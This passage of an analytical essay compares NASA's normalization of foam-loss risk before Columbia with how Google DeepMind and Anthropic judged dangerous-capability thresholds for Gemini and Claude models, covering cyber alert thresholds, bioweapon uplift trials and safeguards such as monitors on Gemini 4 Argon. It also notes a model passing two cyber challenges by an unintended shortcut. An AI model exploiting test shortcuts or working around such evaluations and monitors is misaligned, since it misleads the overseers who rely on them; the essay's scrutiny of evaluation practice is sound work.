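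NASA also developed reassuring terms for familiar faults. An "in-family" problem was one that the shuttle programme had experienced, analysed and understood before. An "accepted risk" was a known threat that NASA could not completely eliminate but whose cause it considered unlikely to recur. Foam loss fitted neither definition well, because engineers were still studying whether trapped gas caused it, and it recurred on most flights. Even so, NASA described extensive tile damage on STS-56 in 1993 as "within experience base" and "in family".

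NASA tried to fix the foam. Engineers changed how workers applied it and drilled more vent holes. After heavy damage on STS-87 in 1997, they began a series of nine flight tests. The tests did not produce an effective fix, and NASA eventually closed the anomaly as an accepted risk.

Two flights in this period gave more specific warnings. In December 1988, debris hit Atlantis about 85 seconds into STS-27R. Mission Control had the crew inspect the orbiter with a camera on its robotic arm, and the commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, later said it looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. After landing, engineers counted 707 marks, 298 of them more than an inch across. One tile was missing, but it happened to cover a thick aluminium plate. Gibson thought hot gas might otherwise have burned through the skin. The debris had most likely come from a booster's nose cap, so NASA switched to a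 better material there and closed the matter.

In 1992, Atlantis came back from STS-45 with two gouges in a carbon panel on its right wing, the larger measuring 1.9 by 1.6 inches. NASA recorded the cause as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris", although its safety office was still expressing concern two days before the next launch. Nobody established what had hit the panel, so the damage was not evidence that foam could break one. But it did show that debris could reach and damage the panels, and STS-27R had already shown that losing protection in the wrong place could be fatal.

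### The flight that became only an "action"

NASA numbered shuttle flights in the order it planned them, and Columbia's last mission, STS-107, flew after both STS-112 and STS-113. Thirty-three seconds after STS-112 launched on 7 October 2002, cameras recorded an object falling from the tank and hitting the ring that attached the tank to one of the boosters. The object left a dent about four inches wide and three inches deep in the ring's insulation. The crew's photographs of the tank showed that a corner of the left bipod ramp was missing.

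NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done for earlier foam losses. The committee in charge, under shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore, instead assigned an "action" to the group responsible for the tank, asking it to find the cause and propose a correction by 5 December, although STS-113 was due to launch on 10 November. NASA then moved the deadline to after the planned return of STS-107, so two missions would fly before the group had to explain why the foam had come off.

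The Board thought the schedule had probably influenced this choice. If STS-113 slipped past early December, the crew waiting on the International Space Station would exceed its 180-day limit in orbit, and NASA would miss its target date for launching Node 2, a major station component. The Board also thought that years of flying with foam loss had conditioned managers not to see it as a danger. The record doesn't show how much each contributed.

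On 31 October, Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for launching STS-113. He argued that foam had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue and that the shuttle had flown 112 times without dangerous foam damage, including three known flights with bipod losses. He also cited the workers' long experience and said, incorrectly, that NASA had not changed the ramp's design. Smelser said the probability of losing foam was no higher or lower than on previous flights, which the Board observed meant it was just as high as before.

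The figure of 112 flights made the evidence look much stronger than it was, because only flights on which the ramp lost foam provided evidence about what such a loss would do. By the calculation applied earlier to Challenger's 24 predecessors, three survived losses are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 63% per loss. Including all six losses up to that date lowers the bound only to 39%. Engineers could reasonably believe that the true chance was much smaller, because foam is so light, but they would have had to test that belief with impact experiments, since the flight record could do little to support it.

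NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area on the next flight. It had counted one loss in 61 flights, leaving out three known earlier losses, and had assumed that both ramps were equally likely to shed foam. The 99% probably came from halving the 1.6% loss rate to get 0.8% for each ramp. But nobody had ever seen the right ramp lose foam, and the real rate for the left ramp was about 10%.

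Senior safety officials questioned Smelser's case. The participants agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", which acknowledged that it could be dangerous. They still approved the launch, and nobody changed the tank. NASA also didn't update its written hazard analysis, because its procedures required a new analysis when engineers changed a design or replaced a part, but not when a part behaved unexpectedly in flight.

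STS-113 launched at night and produced no usable pictures of the foam. NASA's readiness review documents for STS-107 did not mention the foam loss on STS-112, because the rules required a discussion of open anomalies but not of open actions. NASA had classified the loss as an action, the lower category, which kept it out of the review even though NASA still didn't know its cause.

### The strike that managers thought was harmless

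The foam hit Columbia 81.9 seconds after launch, and analysts found the strike in the launch footage the next day. Some engineers wanted pictures taken of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to request them and did not have the crew inspect the damage. Columbia had no robotic arm on this mission, so the crew could not repeat the camera inspection from STS-27R. NASA had recently accepted flying with foam losses as safe, so the managers treated the strike as a repair job for after landing.

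Even after the accident, Dittemore told reporters that foam was an unlikely cause and that managers were comfortable with their earlier assessments. NASA had never tested what a piece of bipod foam would do to the front edge of a wing. In July 2003, investigators fired a block of foam weighing about 1.7 pounds at a panel from another orbiter, at more than 500 miles per hour, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. The test showed that foam could seriously damage an orbiter, contrary to the belief behind years of decisions, though it could not prove exactly what had happened to Columbia.

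### How a first acceptance stretched

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw NASA's first decision to tolerate foam damage as a turning point because it set a precedent, as the first accepted erosion had done for the O-rings. When foam fell off again, engineers now saw the shuttle behaving as their analysis had predicted, rather than failing to meet the requirement. They added each worse case to the experience base, which the Board compared to an "elastic waistband", and then used the larger range to justify accepting still more damage.

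Engineers also examined each incident separately, whereas the Board could look back over the whole series. Someone who reads many system cards has a similar advantage over a committee deciding about one model, but also runs the risk of hindsight that Vaughan warned about.

The Board based this explanation on Vaughan's theory, and she helped write the chapter that contains it. The explanation's agreement with her earlier account of Challenger is therefore not independent confirmation. Booster engineers wrote increasingly worried memos before Challenger, but the Board found no comparable series of memos about foam. The foam case therefore fits the idea of a sincerely shared belief better, at least until engineers raised concerns during Columbia's last flight.

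NASA could stop flights when it recognised a danger. It grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and over cracked metal balls in the struts that supported propellant lines. In both cases, it was easy to see how the fault could destroy a shuttle. Schedule pressure alone therefore cannot explain why NASA kept flying despite foam loss. Managers were willing to lose time on problems they considered serious, but they did not consider foam loss serious.

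The delays to correct the struts and other faults also used up the spare time in the space station schedule, so NASA had even less reason to hold up a launch for something it had classified as routine. This is a fairly ordinary way to set priorities, and it would have worked if the classification had been correct. But NASA had no requirement to retest the classification after a large piece of foam came off, before relying on it for another launch.

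### Reforms that wore away

NASA made many changes after Challenger. It moved control of the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center to headquarters, so that information would reach senior managers more reliably. It also created a headquarters safety office, but did not give it the direct authority over all safety work that the Presidential Commission had recommended. Each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director.

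Over the following years, Congress and successive administrations held down NASA's budget while the agency pursued the space station and other ambitious projects. The shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. Managers cut staff and transferred more work, including some safety oversight, to contractors, so NASA relied more on contractors' judgment and had fewer people to check it. The Board concluded that these decisions had undone many of the reforms, and that schedule pressure and a weak safety system had returned.

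NASA introduced the term "in-family" after Challenger as part of a reform meant to make people pay more attention to unfamiliar, "out-of-family" problems. But this meant paying less attention to familiar ones, including foam. Meanwhile, officials believed that the shuttle had become much safer. In September 2001, William Readdy, a senior NASA official, testified that its risk had fallen by more than a factor of five.

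Some of the reforms after Challenger worked. NASA redesigned the booster joint that had caused the accident, and the new joint flew on every later mission without causing another loss. But NASA had not kept the arrangements that were supposed to catch the next dangerous fault.

### Near misses that felt like successes

The shuttle histories cannot show whether surviving a danger makes people take more risks, because they have no comparison group that faced the same decisions without that experience. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this experimentally in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, defining a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure.

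In the first study, participants including students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose project failed. Evidently, even people who worked in spaceflight judged a decision by its result.

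Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether information about near misses changed people's own choices. Participants ran a simulated rover mission on Mars and decided each day what the rover should do, using data on failures and estimates of damage to its wheels. One group also read a paragraph about past near misses, and they chose the riskier option more often than the other group.

Dillon and Tinsley found that near-miss information made participants feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They speculated that the feeling came from quick associations with earlier good outcomes, while the estimate came from deliberate reasoning. If they were right, showing a manager the correct probability may not be enough to change the decision. However, the simulation had much smaller stakes than a real launch, and the participants did not work within an organisation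 with reviews and dissenting colleagues.

Feeling safer after a success can be rational, because successes are evidence that a machine is reliable. But a near miss can be evidence that it is unreliable. Suppose a machine has either a 10% or a 40% chance of failing on each run, and its operator considers the two equally likely. Near misses with visible damage happen on 5% of runs if the machine is the safer kind and on 20% if it is the riskier kind. After one run, the operator should revise the estimate as follows.

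| What the operator knows about the first run | Chance of failure on the next run |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% |
| It succeeded without damage | 20% |
| It was a near miss | 34% |
| It did not fail, with no further detail | 22% |

An operator who records the near miss simply as a success will lower the estimate from 25% to 22%, when it should rise to 34%. The error comes from leaving out the most important part of the evidence before applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. NASA did much the same when it counted flights with bipod losses among its 112 safe flights. An AI developer would repeat the mistake if it counted an earlier near-threshold model only as a release without known harm.

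### Escapes and almost-disasters

A near miss can make people more or less careful, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied this effect in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using decisions about hazards including hurricanes and a dangerous storm approaching an oil rig. Seeing a near miss as a disaster that had not happened led people to underestimate later danger and take more risks, while seeing it as a disaster that had almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged them to protect themselves.

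In an account for PreventionWeb, the researchers call the first kind of near miss "resilient", because people conclude that the system can cope, and the second kind "vulnerable". In their example, trees that happen to stand in the right place protect a house from a mudslide. The owner can conclude that the house is safe from mudslides, or that it would be gone without those trees.

The loss of a tile on STS-27R looks like a vulnerable near miss, since the orbiter may have survived only because a thick plate lay underneath. NASA's response focused on the material that had fallen off the booster, and it did not apply the lesson to foam. Managers treated the STS-112 foam strike as a resilient near miss because they reasoned that nothing serious had followed, though they acknowledged that the piece was large and had caused damage.

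Experimenters can call a decision too risky because they set the odds in the scenarios. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know whether they were lucky or the system was robust. Treating every anomaly as a near disaster would also be a mistake, because an organisation that did so might never launch anything. The experiments support the more limited conclusion that people's choices after a near miss depend partly on which part of the event they notice. A review should therefore establish what prevented the disaster and whether it would work again.

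### When organisations do learn

Real organisations can learn from near misses, at least when the danger is obvious. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined US airlines' records from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or a competitor's. Airlines also improved after near misses in which the possible danger was plain, but not after incidents that lacked clear signs of serious danger. Similarly, NASA was willing to stop flights for cracked strut balls but not for foam. Airlines fly far more often than shuttles did, which makes patterns easier for both researchers and airlines to detect.

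Leaders may also affect what people recognise as a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that Peter Madsen, one of the researchers on the airline study, found that NASA identified more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the significance of a project. Design World reports that the study used anomalies on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. Columbia flew during a period when NASA was reporting few near misses. The finding is encouraging, but an organisation can recognise a near miss without fixing the problem. NASA recognised the foam loss on STS-112 within days and still flew twice without correcting it.

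Reported near misses can fall because engineers have fixed the problems or because they have stopped considering them worth reporting. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, describe research by Dillon and others that tracked reported anomalies across shuttle missions. The number fell in the years before Challenger and again before Columbia. Dillon's team thought normalization was a more likely explanation than successful repairs. The history of foam strikes supports that interpretation for one kind of anomaly, but a count of reports alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

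### What 33 studies can establish

Researchers have applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals, oil refineries, railways and many other workplaces. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for papers on the normalization of deviance or of risk, and found 147 after removing duplicates. They kept 33 that dealt with safety in high-risk industries, 14 of them about healthcare. They excluded papers that discussed only the shuttle disasters, so their findings don't come only from NASA.

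The papers describe the same drift in different industries, often under pressure to produce more. Experienced pilots told researchers they had become used to flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than less experienced colleagues. Railway staff described a change in how signals were interpreted, which let trains move faster but made drivers more likely to pass a stop signal. Several papers also warn that a new safety measure can make workers feel protected enough to neglect older precautions.

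Sedlar and colleagues combined these themes into a cycle. Production pressure, leadership, workplace culture and the design of procedures influence how people perceive a risk and whether they depart from the rules. When a departure does no harm, it leads to another. They call the framework preliminary.

The evidence is too weak to show how often the process leads to disaster. The review classifies 13 of its 33 papers as conceptual and another seven as case studies or collections of them. None of the 33 is a controlled experiment. The team did not formally assess the quality of the studies, because the tools for doing so don't suit conceptual papers, and it left out 20 papers because it could not obtain the full text. Many of the remaining studies start from accidents or malpractice claims, so, like Vaughan's work on Challenger, they cannot show how many other workplaces became used to similar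 dangers and never had an accident.

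## Google DeepMind: alert thresholds reached while the capability level is judged unmet

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its main capability thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below each one. Between spring 2025 and February 2026, four of its most capable Gemini models, one after another, reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google judged that none of them had reached the critical capability level and released all four. In October 2026, it was less definite about their successor, Gemini 4 Argon.

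### What Google must do after an alert

The rules come from Google's Frontier Safety Framework. In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to apply a plan of safeguards once a model passed its "early warning evaluations", tests meant to give notice before a model reached a capability level. Version 2, from February 2025, added a specific alert threshold to these tests. A model that reaches the threshold may reach the capability level before the next round of testing.

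Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap between the alert threshold and the capability level a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next tests will reach the capability level. This assumption is safe only if the gap is larger than any improvement Google might make between tests. Once a model reaches the alert threshold, Google can no longer rely on the buffer and needs direct evidence that the model is below the capability level. It also needs new evidence for every more capable model after that, because the alert doesn't show how far above the threshold a model is.

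Under Google DeepMind's current rules, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google responds to an alert by assessing how close the model is to the capability level, analysing the risk and drawing up a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards. But if Google finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the capability level, the plan may include changing the threshold that triggered the alert. This can be sensible, since an alert that comes far too early is not much use.

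Google can still deploy a model that reaches an alert threshold if it judges the model to be below every capability level.

Google also changed its definitions of the capability levels. Under version 2, a model reached the cyber level if it cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Since version 3 (September 2025), the model has to give enough help with such attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict measures. The new cyber definition is harder for an outsider to apply than the old one because the framework puts no number on "severe", although expected harm is arguably what a safety policy should be about.

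### Four cyber alerts, three kinds of reason

Google tests cyber ability mainly with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model breaks into a simulated system to retrieve hidden information. The hard ones are at the level of an experienced security professional. A model gets many attempts at each challenge, and Google counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Model | Hard challenges solved | Alert threshold | Capability level, and Google's reason |
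|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | 6 of 12, as reported that November | Reached | Not reached; Google later said it had confirmed this |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 4 of 12 | Reached | Not reached, because the model still struggled with the hard challenges |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12, and 0 of 13 in a new set | Reached | Not reached, because the model solved none of the new set |
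| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | No score given | Reached | Not reached, because the model gave too little help to attackers |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | See below | See below | Google "cannot rule out" that the model is approaching the level |

The table leaves out Google's smaller Flash models. It also covers two versions of the framework, because Google redefined the cyber level between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. All four models reached an alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 ("uplift" means the help a model gives beyond what people could do without it), but nobody outside Google can tell whether the threshold stayed the same.

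Google judged the capability level unmet each time, but its reasons changed. For Deep Think, it relied on the challenges the model had failed. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of those, so Google relied on harder ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it stated the conclusion without naming a test.

People could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first of these models, before they could read any account of its safety tests. Google launched it in late March 2025 without a system card, and critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke the company's public commitments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published later and last updated on 9 May, promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available.

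### From Deep Think to Gemini 3 Pro

Google's reasoning is clearest in two documents published about three months apart. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 17 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. It says that Deep Think continued to struggle with the harder challenges, "which are representative of real-world scenarios". If the hard challenges resemble real attacks and the model fails most of them, it is reasonable to conclude that the model gives attackers limited help. By the same reasoning, a model that solves almost all of them should be near or above the capability level.

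Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model solved 11 of 12 challenges in a first set. It used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google's experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. Google then tested the model on a second set of 13 challenges, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from beginning to end, and Google concluded from these "preliminary results" that the model was below the capability level.

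Google had good reason to introduce a new test. It said it commissioned the second set because it expected models to become too capable for the first, which covers single tasks such as writing an exploit for a known weakness. A real attacker has to link many such tasks together. An evaluator also learns very little from a test on which its models already score close to the maximum.

But the new result, 0 of 13, is weaker evidence than it appears. By the calculation applied earlier to shuttle flights, it is compatible with a model that can solve up to 21% of such challenges. Google also did not say how many of the 13 a model would have to solve to reach the capability level, so if a later model solves three, readers won't know whether Google should change its verdict.

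The test is also mismatched to the capability level, because it measures whether a model can complete an attack alone, while the level is about how much a model helps human attackers. If an attack has six stages and a model can do all of them except the second, it would score zero, yet it could save a skilled attacker most of the work. Google had made a similar point about another set of tests in the Deep Think card, warning that those tests could not rule out this level because people might get help with parts of an attack that the tests did not cover. A count of the stages Gemini 3 Pro completed would have been much more informative than the number of full attacks.

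Google dropped that other set of tests in November, saying it added little to the main benchmark. Deep Think had solved 73 of the 76 easy challenges and all 13 of the medium ones, so those could show little further improvement. But it had solved only 3 of the 13 hard ones, which left Gemini 3 Pro plenty of room to improve, and keeping them would have given readers a second comparison between the two models.

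The jump to 11 may also partly reflect changes in the test conditions. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt and extra tools, including web search, and cautioned that the scores of different models were not strictly comparable. It said it cared more about measuring new models accurately than about keeping the conditions constant. That is the right priority for finding out whether a model is dangerous, but it makes the trend harder to interpret.

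The number of attempts also affects the score. A model with a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, and a 63% chance in 100. This may explain why two of Google's comparisons seem inconsistent. In August Google said Deep Think, which solved 4 of 12 challenges, had improved on the 2.5 Pro models, but in November it said the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. It had given 2.5 Pro 50 attempts in the first comparison and 100 in the second. Gemini 3 Pro had 75, so extra attempts cannot explain its lead over 2.5 Pro.

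### A score without a line, and a verdict without a score

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reported "an increase in cyber capabilities" over Gemini 3 Pro. It did extra cyber testing because earlier models had reached the alert threshold, and tested the model with and without Deep Think mode, which uses more computation on each problem. The extra computation did not make the model more capable in these tests. Google published no cyber scores. It referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which came out three months before the new model, for details of its evaluations.

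An outsider therefore cannot check whether Gemini 3.1 Pro solved any of the 13 full attacks, or whether Google used the same 13. Readers know that the model improved and that the verdict stayed the same, but not how close the model is to the capability level. In the same card, Google gave numbers for manipulation and AI research, where it judged the model to be below the alert thresholds, but not for the one area where the model had reached the alert threshold.

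In AI research, by contrast, Google described Gemini 3 Pro as "substantially below" the alert threshold and Gemini 3.1 Pro as "beneath" it, without saying what score would trigger an alert. Google measures this ability with a set of engineering tasks called RE-Bench, on which a score of 1 matches a human-written reference solution. Deep Think averaged 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. Google's judgment may well be right, because a model can beat the reference solution on short tasks and still be far from replacing a research team. But the scores are rising, and readers can't tell how close they are to the threshold.

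### The biological alert that went away

Google's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons produced one alert, and Google placed two later models below the alert threshold.

| Model | Main evidence | Alert threshold | Capability level, and Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Question sets; attack scenarios tested by 15 experts | Reached | Undecided at release; later judged not reached |
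| Gemini 3 Pro | Question sets; expert scenarios; a laboratory trial of older models | Not reached under the new framework | Not reached, because its answers lacked novelty and detail |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No test scores given | Not reached | Not reached, because its answers still lacked novelty and detail for critical stages |
| Gemini 4 Argon | See below | See below | Google "cannot rule out" that the model is approaching the level in biology |

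The experts thought Deep Think helped substantially more than web search with some parts of an attack. Google could not rule out that the model had reached the capability level, so as a precaution it added safeguards against dangerous answers, automated monitoring backed by human review, and a process for disabling accounts that misused the model. Its security for the model's weights already met the standard for that level. Before launch, an internal council reviewed a written argument that these measures dealt with the risk. The measures amounted to a precautionary designation, though Google did not call them that, and they went considerably further than a note in a system card.

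By November, Google had decided after further analysis that Deep Think had not reached the capability level. It also found that Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold Deep Think had reached, saying this was because the new framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions, and the two did not differ significantly on a test of virology troubleshooting. But the experts who tested Gemini 3 Pro in attack scenarios found only "minimal uplift", mostly time saved.

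Several things could explain this. The new definition counts help to medium-resourced attackers as well as low-resourced ones, which on its own should make the level easier to reach. But it also requires additional expected harm at severe scale, which could make it harder. Google may have tested different scenarios, or Deep Think's longer reasoning may have helped it more with attack planning than with exam questions. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations, and Google did not describe the analysis that led it to conclude Deep Think had not reached the level.

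In assessing Gemini 3 Pro, Google considered preliminary results from a randomised trial that an outside company, Panoplia Laboratories, was running to test whether AI models helped novices with practical laboratory work. Such a trial is much closer to the real danger than a multiple-choice test, but this one used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other existing models, so it was only indirect evidence about Gemini 3 Pro.

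Google changed its wording again in February, when it described Gemini 3.1 Pro's information as "highly accurate and actionable", but still not novel or complete enough for the critical stages of an attack. In November, it had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as "accurate and occasionally actionable". Because the newer model had improved on accuracy and actionability, the judgment that it had not reached the capability level now relied more heavily on its answers' lack of novelty and completeness.

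Google kept its safeguards in this area for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even without an alert. In April 2026 it added a lower "tracked capability level" for these weapons, which covers attacks that would be significant but not severe. It also raised the recommended security for models that reach the main biological and cyber levels. It added no lower level for cyber, where its models kept reaching the alert threshold.

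### Gemini 4 Argon

The run of "not reached" verdicts ended with Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026. Google describes a "significant step up" in dangerous capabilities in the summary of its safety report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model", meaning the model without safeguards, "approaching" the capability levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

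The word "approaching" makes the verdict on Argon odd. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google's standard phrase for a model that might have reached a critical capability level (CCL) was "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and Google promised to apply safeguards to any such model. Read literally, "approaching" is weaker, and it would have been true of every model that had reached the cyber alert threshold since 2025. But Google also says it introduced new safeguards in response to the rise in capability. Mowshowitz takes the finding to mean that Argon may have crossed important thresholds, and he calls the report's presentation of those thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

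Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google first released Argon to selected cyber defenders and said it was strengthening its cyber and weapons safeguards before a wider release. Google also set up monitors that watch the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. The defenders receive a version without the cyber restrictions, so the main protection against misuse of that version is Google's choice of who gets it.

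Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 200 pages, compared with nine for the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro card. It has separate sections on threat models, outside testing and how well the safeguards resist attack. The added length did not always make the results easier to judge, and Mowshowitz complains that he often had no way to tell what a score meant.

Google will increasingly have to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Its current framework lets it consider how often people have tried to misuse models at the same level, and accept weaker safeguards if the record suggests that such attempts are rare. It can also consider whether a competitor already offers a similar model with less protection. Both factors can be relevant to how much risk a release adds. But Google might not notice all misuse, and if each company relies on comparisons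 with the others, the standard can fall for all of them.

Argon shows that, even after repeated alerts, Google was not automatically judging the capability level "not reached". It is harder to say whether Google changed its verdict at the right model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than a model that had already solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, and without its scores nobody outside the company can tell how close it came to the capability level.

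## Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons thresholds from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 5.5

In May 2025 a Claude model scored just under a line that Anthropic, its developer, had set for biological weapons, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. That line belonged to the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds. Anthropic then judged successive new models to be below the higher threshold, with decreasing confidence, and in June 2026 it placed one of them "near the border".

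### Two thresholds with changing names

Both thresholds come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. The higher threshold covers help for expert teams and state programmes, mainly with new kinds of weapon.

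Until early 2026 Anthropic called these thresholds CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Each number matched the AI Safety Level (ASL), or set of safeguards, that a model at that threshold needed, so a model at CBRN-3 needed ASL-3 safeguards. The system cards often used "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" for the thresholds themselves. The current names, CB-1 and CB-2, cover only chemical and biological weapons.

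| Threshold | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| CBRN-3 (2025) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon and use it |
| CB-1 (2026) | The same, for chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| CBRN-4 (2025) | Substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, for example by designing new weapons |
| CB-2, earlier wording (2026) | Help moderately resourced teams that have expert support |
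| CB-2, wording since May 2026 | Replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon |

CB-1 is nearly the same as CBRN-3, but the higher threshold has changed much more. In May 2025 Anthropic called its work on the higher threshold preliminary and said it might revise the threshold. Revision is reasonable while a company is still working out which dangers matter most, but it becomes a problem if a model that would have crossed the old threshold falls below the new one. Anthropic's 2026 results raise that possibility.

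### A forecast and a precaution

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, states that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the lower threshold that the existing ASL-2 safeguards were enough. Unusually for a system card, it also forecasts a "substantial probability" that the next model would need ASL-3.

The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already mixed. The model scored 69.7% on a test that had it work through the steps of acquiring a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out that a model had reached the threshold, and a score above 80% as a sign that it had. In two trials, people who used the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.1 times as high as the plans of people who had only the internet. One Anthropic employee scored 91%. But nobody produced a convincing plan without a critical failure,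 and Anthropic gave this considerable weight.

After the release, Anthropic decided to put safeguards on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. With the safeguards ready, saying "we cannot rule it out" would not delay the launch, which made it much easier to admit doubt when the results came in. NASA was in a harder position in 1982 because it had no replacement for the booster joint when it accepted that the joint had no reliable backup.

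Anthropic tested the next model, Claude Opus 4, by giving groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
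| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic calls this ratio "uplift". Its threat analysis had suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still concluded that the result was too close to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. It released the smaller Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

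The designation was precautionary. Anthropic never found that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and some evidence suggested that it had not. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and well short of the 27 that Anthropic counted as reaching the threshold. Other evidence was more worrying. Opus 4 scored 83% on one of two long virology tasks, above the 80% cutoff, and Deloitte's experts thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level in the trials than both Google search and earlier models.

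### How much the ratio could bear

The uncertainty in the trial's results supports Anthropic's caution. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the Opus 4 ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6, and the 2.8 line is well inside it. The ratio also depends heavily on how well the internet-only group happened to do. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's 63% would have put it over the line.

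The grading added further uncertainty. When Deloitte applied an updated rubric to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, the model's uplift fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, a drop about twice as large as the gap between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 line.

No result in this trial could have reached the upper cut-off, a fivefold uplift, which Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic also gave an alternative cut-off, a gain of 80 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could still have failed to rule the threshold out.

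### From written plans to a laboratory

Anthropic describes such written trials as "substantially weaker proxies" for the real world, where people also need materials, persistence and practical skill. Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), published shortly after the Opus 4 release, asks whether such tests measure a model's potential to help amateurs develop biological weapons at all.

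*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices did practical laboratory work modelled on the steps needed to produce a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core set of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did. By contrast, people with Opus 4 had scored two and a half times as high as people without it on written tasks.

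The trial is good evidence that test scores can overstate practical help, but weaker evidence that the help was negligible. The percentages correspond to 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76, so few that the 95% range for the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore could not exclude an effect as large as the threshold Anthropic had used for Opus 4. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

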